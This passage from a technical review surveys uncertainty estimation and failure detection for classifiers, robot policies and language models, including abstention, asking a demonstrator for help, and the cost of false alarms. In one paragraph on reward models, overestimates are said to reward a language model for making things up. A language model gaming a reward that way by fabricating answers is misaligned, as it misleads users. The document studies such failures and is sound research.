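Kristiadi and colleagues obtained Σ with a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights using the curvature of the loss. It needs no retraining, but the user must choose the prior variance of the weights. They chose a value that gave high confidence on familiar images and low confidence on uniform noise, so their method also uses outside examples, though only to set this variance.

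The theorem covers classification with two classes. In tests with ten classes and noise scaled up 2,000 times, treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. The average stayed at 99.9% for a network trained on handwritten digits. Treating the weights of all layers as uncertain lowered the digit network's average to 55.6%, but predictions took about 24 times as long.

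On realistic images, much of the effect was a general drop in confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9% on house numbers, and from 97.1% to 92.8% on its own test images. Its ability to tell the two sets of images apart barely improved, from 0.958 to 0.964 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

A squashed Gaussian policy would benefit less than a classifier, because its actions become extreme as the standard deviation before the tanh grows. A classifier can average over extreme draws to get a moderate probability, but a policy has to carry out one of them.

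### Layers that try to preserve distance

The variance of a Gaussian process in the last layer stops growing, but the process, like HetStat, measures distance between learned features rather than inputs. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) addresses both problems. Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020) introduced it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*.

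The fuller account by Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, begins with a classifier that must minimise its worst possible loss without any information about the labels of unfamiliar inputs. For common losses, including cross-entropy, the best prediction is a weighted average of the trained network's output and equal probabilities for every class. The weight on the network's output is the probability that the input is familiar. If the network predicts 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for an input with a 30% chance of being familiar, the best prediction is about 0.53, 0.24 and 0.24.

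Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is cautious. A CIFAR-10 network trained without pickup trucks can still reasonably classify one as a truck. But the rule shows why a network needs a measure of how far an input is from the training data.

SNGP makes two changes to a network:

1. The last layer becomes an approximate Gaussian process, built from random waves like the stationary features in HetStat.
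2. Spectral normalisation limits the size of the weight matrices in the earlier layers, so that those layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much.

The second change relies on residual blocks, which compute h(x) = x + g(x) and are common in modern networks. If g's outputs for two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1, then the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Over ten blocks with α = 0.1, the combined factor lies between 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, it lies between 0.001 and 58, a range too wide to guarantee much.

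Liu and colleagues tested the changes separately on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. With only the Gaussian process layer, the network was confident near a group of unfamiliar points, because the earlier layers had moved those points close to the training data. With only spectral normalisation, it was confident far from the training data. With both changes, it was uncertain in both places.

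Real classifiers can't satisfy the distance guarantee strictly. They lose information by reducing thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features, and a very tight limit would keep each block from computing anything useful. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, sets the limit at 6.0, far above the 1 that the guarantee requires. Even preserving distances exactly would be of limited use for images, since pixel distances are a poor guide to similarity.

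SNGP nevertheless works well in practice. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as detecting unfamiliar inputs as well as an ensemble while using close to the computing resources of a single network. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) found that SNGP detected unfamiliar tissue images substantially better than an ordinary network or one with dropout.

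### Why ensembles disagree

An ensemble is a set of copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. Training corrects every copy towards the same answers near the data, but each copy keeps more of its own initial function farther away, so disagreement between the copies can indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

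In the three-unit steering policy, copies with c = 0, 1 and 2 all output −0.4 at s = 0.4. At s = 3 they output −3, −0.6 and 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 2. Averaging also helps classifiers. If two copies are each 99.98% confident in a different class, their average gives each class about 50%.

If both copies choose the same class, the average is still 99.98%. Liu and colleagues point out that an ensemble inherits any error its members share, including high confidence far from the data. Members share these errors when their extrapolation is determined by the architecture and training method rather than the random starting weights. For example, strong weight decay would pull c to zero in every copy of the steering policy. The copies would then agree on full left, which happens to be correct, but they would agree just as closely if the road curved the other way.

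Adding members to an ensemble doesn't necessarily help. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) tested ensembles whose members share every layer except the last. For networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, false positives became more frequent as the ensemble grew from 5 to 100 members.

### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

Rocha and colleagues tested an ensemble of six networks on the function sin(x² + y²), called a radial chirp because its waves get closer together farther from the centre. The training data were 1,200 points in a quarter ring, between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre. The test points lay between 2.2 and 4 units away.

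The ensemble's average error on these points was more than 4, although the function stays between −1 and 1. The disagreement between members was only about a quarter of the error. In a related test on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre, the disagreement was only 9% of the error. The researchers explain that ReLU networks all extrapolate in straight lines, which tend to go in the same direction.

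They also checked which test points had answers that the training data already determined. Let u = x² + y², which runs from 1 to 4.84 in the training data. The sine repeats every 6.28, so a point with u = 8 has the same value as one with u = 1.72, which lies in the training range, but a point with u = 12 has no counterpart there. Of the test points, 56.3% had a counterpart in the training range.

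Measures of unfamiliarity wrongly ranked the settled points as more uncertain than the unsettled ones. The settled points were farther from the training data, at an average of 1.16 units compared with 0.82 for the unsettled points, and the ensemble disagreed more about them. A detector based on distance would reject all the distant points, including those with known answers. By contrast, a search through mathematical formulas found sin(x² + y²) from the same training data, and this formula predicted the settled points almost perfectly.

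The training data determine the answers only for a system that knows or assumes that the function repeats. The data cover 0.61 of a period, and the earlier sine experiments showed how many other functions can fit such a window. Rocha and colleagues say that what the data determine depends on which functions are considered. When they removed the sine from the search's building blocks, the search returned a wrong formula without a warning, though the formula's poor fit to the training data revealed the problem.

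Rejecting the settled points was also right for the ensemble, whose error on them was 4.43. The distance detector correctly indicated that these networks should not be trusted there, but it could not show whether a better model would predict these points accurately. The ensemble's disagreement failed more seriously because it greatly understated the error.

### The choice of prior

Bayesian methods average over many functions, but their uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior. Suppose the steering data contain 100 offsets spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 metres, and the driver's commands have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Bayesian straight-line model with a wide prior on its slope predicts −3 at s = 3, before the steering limit is applied, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A Gaussian process with the kernel exp(−r²/2) predicts a value near 0 with a standard deviation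 near 1. Both predictions are exact Bayesian results from the same data, and in this example the more confident model is right.

Ordinary networks often have priors that are poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible, and found that with common architectures the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, found similar behaviour in networks of finite width. Better approximations of Bayesian inference would therefore not solve the problem. D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior suited to detection may generalise worse.

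Bayesian averaging can make the predictions themselves worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) describe a Bayesian network that beat an ordinary one by more than 5 percentage points on normal CIFAR-10 images. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and the ordinary one 69%.

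Handwritten digits give the simplest example of the cause. The corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image. The weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero, so the data don't constrain them, and their posterior is the same as the prior. If a test image has bright corners, the Bayesian network multiplies those pixels by random weights drawn from the prior. In an ordinary network, weight decay has pulled these weights to zero, so the bright corners don't affect its output.

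The weight c in the steering policy behaves the same way. If its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training leaves that distribution unchanged. The output at s = 3 is −3 + 2.4c, so a policy that draws c from this distribution steers right about 11% of the time. An ordinary policy with weight decay sets c to zero and always steers left there, as the driver would. The Bayesian policy therefore steers worse in this state, although it represents the lack of evidence about c more accurately.

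Izmailov and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond constant pixels to any combination of inputs that never varies in the training data. Priors that give the weights little variance along these combinations improved the results. Many cheaper approximations of Bayesian inference, including ensembles, avoid the problem because they leave the weights along these combinations close to zero or to their starting values. On most of the altered images, ensembles did better than the more exact Bayesian networks.

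### How detection methods rank

Recent comparisons have not found one best method. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores computed from a trained image classifier. It grouped the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far by how much they differed from the training images.

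For convolutional networks, scores based on the logits did best on near images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on farther ones. For fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores on middle and far images mostly measured how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. Simple probability scores, such as the classifier's confidence, were best at detecting mistakes on familiar images.

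The researchers also tried to predict which scores would suit a network from the geometry of its features on the training data, without using any unfamiliar images. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. Its shortlists of scores reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80% compared with always using the best single score. But on fine-tuned transformers and networks trained on ImageNet, the shortlists did about as well as random ones of the same size.

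Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a different task from estimating uncertainty accurately. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared methods on 13 datasets where the correct amount of uncertainty due to limited data was known. A variant of SNGP was one of the two methods that estimated it most accurately. When the methods were trained on white wines and tested on detecting red ones, however, ensembles did best. Their members' predictions differed more for red wines, while the uncertainty estimates of the two most accurate methods hardly changed.

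Most of these comparisons use classifiers that make one prediction per input. A method that ranks well in them may still be unsuitable for a policy, as ensembles were in the door-opening test by Rudner and colleagues.

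## Choosing what a policy does when it does not know

A policy still has to act after a detector flags a state as unfamiliar, and an output that represents uncertainty may not be safe to carry out. The uniform distribution that Palenicek and colleagues aim for away from the demonstrations suits a learner in a simulator, where the only consequence of a bad attempt is a restart.

On a road, the same output would be dangerous. Suppose the steering car is 3 metres from the lane centre, and a command a moves it 0.1a metres sideways per step. The driver would steer full left and bring the car to 1 metre from the centre in 20 steps, or one second. If the policy instead draws each command uniformly between −1 and 1, the commands mostly cancel out, and after 20 steps the car has about a 75% chance of still being between 2.7 and 3.3 metres from the centre.

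### Comparing fallback actions

The table gives a case where each of five fallback actions suits and one where it does harm.

| Fallback | Suits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | A learner in a simulator that can restart | A car on a road |
| Average action | A car on a straight road when glare blinds the camera for a moment | A car nearing a red light, if the driver was always cruising in the recordings |
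| Stopping | A robot arm above an empty table | A car in the fast lane of a motorway |
| Handing over to a person | An office assistant whose questions can wait | A car at 90 km/h, which covers 25 metres while the driver takes one second to react |
| Returning to familiar states | A robot whose camera has lost sight of the objects | A robot that would spill what it is carrying on the way back |

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested fallbacks from the same situations. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot every few steps, then restored it later and tried two continuations. Either the policy carried on, or the arm paused, put down anything it seemed to be holding and backed away before the policy resumed. They counted a moment as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from there was at least 50%.

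Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed attempts on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, 14 contained a moment from which the policy could recover by carrying on, and 33 contained one from which it could recover if the arm backed away first. For π0.5, the count was 25 of 55 either way. When the researchers added noise to OpenVLA-OFT's actions on standard tasks, backing away reduced the count from 50 to 43 of 51. A policy that fails because of random noise can probably often succeed by trying again, so backing away only uses up time.

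### Making abstention the default

Kang and colleagues showed that reversion to the OCS can produce a cautious action without a separate detector. In their experiment, a policy could name the class of a CIFAR-10 photograph or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each of the eleven options, and the policy chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

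If the network ignores the photograph, its best prediction for each option is that option's average reward. Each of the ten classes is correct a tenth of the time, so its average is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining has an average reward of 0 and choosing a class has an average reward of −3.5, so a network that reverts to these averages abstains. As researchers added more noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards for the classes moved towards −3.5 and the policy abstained more often.

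A standard classifier learns which option is best for each training image. Abstaining is never the best option, because choosing the correct class always gets a higher reward. The classifier's optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that minimizes average training loss, therefore gives abstaining no probability. In experiments, the classifier almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the images were. A cloned policy has the same problem if the expert never abstains in the demonstrations.

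The researchers made the same comparison on three more datasets. In one, the networks were trained on product photographs of household objects and then tested on clip art and other artwork. The two methods earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

Kang and colleagues also compared the reward predictor with an ideal policy, a classifier whose confidence they had corrected using the unfamiliar test images. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, so this policy answers only when p is above 80%. The reward predictor's results were closer to the ideal policy's than to the standard classifier's, although they doubt that their method beats the best existing ones.

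The predictions don't have to revert completely. A predicted reward of 0.9 for the best class on a familiar image falls below zero after moving about a fifth of the way to −3.5. But it has to move toward −3.5, and impulse noise and adversarial changes can strengthen a network's features instead. The policy might then give a confident wrong answer. With only a few inputs, the predicted reward for an answer might also keep rising in a straight line outside the training range.

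The OCS must also be a cautious choice, and whether it is depends on the training data as well as the rewards. If 90% of the training images showed cars, always answering "car" would earn an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points, and a network that reverted to its OCS would label every unfamiliar image a car.

### Language models that say they do not know

Fine-tuning can give a language model a similar default. Kang and colleagues found that on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 7B defaulted to the answers it had learned for unfamiliar training questions. They then tried to make "I don't know" the default, using TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the original model and counted the wrong ones.

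They fine-tuned three versions of the model. The first learned the correct answer to every training question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions, and it said so more often as test questions became less familiar.

The third version was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but the researchers had assigned them to questions at random. It answered "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore have to match the gaps in the model's knowledge. Because those gaps differ between models, labels chosen for one model may not work well for another.

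In one reinforcement learning test, a correct answer scored 2 points, a wrong answer −3 and abstaining 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct was above 60%. Longer texts often have no answer key, so a second model has to estimate the reward, and that model has its own default prediction for unfamiliar inputs.

Kang and colleagues tested this by training reward models to judge whether answers were correct. The reward models tended to rate other unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar examples in training were correct, and as wrong if they were all wrong. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates, probably because they reward a language model for making things up. Reward models designed to avoid overestimates led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries than standard ones.

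### Imitators that ask for help

Abstaining avoids a mistake but leaves the task undone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that lets the demonstrator act when it is unsure and learns from what the demonstrator does. At each step it works as follows:

1. It keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight, which Bayes' rule updates whenever the demonstrator acts.
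2. It ranks the models by weight and selects every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any selected model gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability.

If h is the history so far and π′ ranges over the selected models, the probabilities are

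P(take action a) = min π′(a | h)
P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ min π′(a | h)

Suppose two models are selected. In a familiar state, one gives left, straight and right the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the other gives them 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. The minimums are 0.88, 0.08 and 0.02, which add up to 0.98, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 2% of the time. At s = 3, the first model still gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, but the second gives 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The minimums now add up to 0.20, so the imitator asks 80% of the time. The three-unit steering policies with c = 0 and c = 2 would differ in this way.

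If the correct model is among those selected, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An ordinary Bayesian imitator can, because it averages its models. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues therefore propose using this kind of imitator as the reference policy for a KL penalty. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

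Let w be the correct model's initial weight and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the correct model stays among those selected forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

This limit is finite, so requests for help become rarer over time. Another theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of an event when the imitator is in control, if the event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control.

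These limits are extremely loose. With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the correct model stays selected with a probability of at least 99%, but the limit on the total is about 7 × 10¹⁵. At 20 decisions per second, the imitator could ask for help at every step for more than 11 million years without exceeding it. With the same values, the further theorem is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−193,000), which in practice means things the demonstrator would never do.

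The imitator did much better in a small simulation, where it had to learn a travel agent's restaurant recommendations for three clients. It began with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

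The theory applies even to environments that cannot restart, but the correct model must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. The designer must also choose an α well below w without knowing w. The theorem about unlikely events requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. The demonstrator must also always be available, which is more realistic for an office assistant than for a car in a skid.

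The amount of computation required is another obstacle. In theory, the list could contain every program that runs within a certain time, but the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues call the method computationally intractable so far and say that it needs approximations. A small ensemble of networks could replace the list, but if all the networks agree on a wrong action, the imitator does not ask for help.

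### Failure detectors for robots

Current robots can follow a simpler rule, which is to stop or call for a person when a score crosses a threshold. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns such a score from successful attempts alone. In its most reliable version, a network learns to turn familiar observations into normally distributed noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce vectors too long for such noise, so the score is the vector's squared length.

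To set the threshold, the method records the scores of further successful attempts and calculates a limit for each moment of the task. Under certain conditions, a new successful attempt has a probability of at least 1 − α of staying below this limit throughout, so with α = 0.05, at most 5% of successful attempts should set off an alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers only successful attempts under familiar conditions.

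The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that did not. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. The alarms usually came before a successful attempt would have finished. The method took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that samples 256 possible action sequences each time.

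False alarms became a serious problem in unfamiliar conditions. In one test, a robot had to fold a crumpled towel next to a spatula it had never seen. In another, it had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, some detectors flagged almost every attempt, including successful ones. The researchers note that many of these successes were slow or jerky. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) criticises FAIL-Detect for not distinguishing harmless anomalies from failures that matter to the task.

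*SAFE* (2025) calls it "overly restrictive" to treat every unseen situation as a failure. It trains a failure detector on the internal features of a vision-language-action model, taken from both successful and failed attempts at several tasks. When the detector raises an alarm, the robot stops or a person takes over. On simulated tasks not used in training, the better version of the detector scored 78 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation of failures from successes scores 100.

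SAFE treats every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, even the start, when the robot may still be doing well. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead took a small share of the training attempts and marked when the failure began. This raised the score for π0 on unseen tasks from 67.7 to 81.8. At the most accurate setting, the alarms came slightly before the average start of the failures. For OpenVLA, the same version of the detector scored 50.3, no better than guessing.

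*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) made the failure detector SAFE more reliable under changed conditions by adding attempts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On a real robot running π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. But sounding an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed.

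To choose the right fallback, a robot may also need to know what went wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested failure detectors on a real robot. They identified the type of failure correctly in 54–57% of cases on familiar tasks but in only 13–22% on unseen tasks, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

### The cost of caution

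A policy that defers in every new state gives up all its useful generalisation. The steering policy would stop at 0.6 metres, even though a smooth continuation of the driver's rule works well there. *SAFE* reports that vision-language-action models typically succeed in 30–60% of attempts at unseen tasks. A robot that refused every new task would lose these successes. Raising the threshold on the failure score keeps more of them but lets more failures go undetected.

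Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when stopping and starting again is worthwhile. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time taken by a typical successful attempt. One of their monitors raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for some time. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, this monitor caught 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220, and interrupted 7.25% of successful attempts.

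In 1,000 attempts, about 137 would fail without the monitor. It catches about 121 of these and saves 87 steps on each, the equivalent of about 11 resets in total. It also interrupts about 63 attempts that would have succeeded. Each of these false alarms requires a reset and a new attempt, which adds the equivalent of about 78 resets in total, about seven times what the early stops save.

The monitor breaks even only if it interrupts at most 1.01% of successful attempts. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less to break even. Actual false-alarm rates can be much higher than intended. A detector modelled on SAFE interrupted 26.5% of successful attempts, although the researchers had set its threshold for 5%.

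Many alarms also came too late for the robot to recover. In the OpenVLA-OFT failures where backing away could have worked, the robot typically had to do so by step 64, long before the monitor's average alarm. A timer that stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168 cost less than the monitor.

Backing away after an alarm instead of resetting cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening for OpenVLA-OFT or π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. Intervention did lower the cost in some tests with weakened policies that failed more often, and lowered it most when 34% of attempts failed.

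In these simulations, failures wasted time but did no damage. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate for false alarms would rise from 1.01% to about 11%. The same monitor would then be worth using. But if the damage usually happened before step 133, most of the monitor's alarms would come too late to prevent it.
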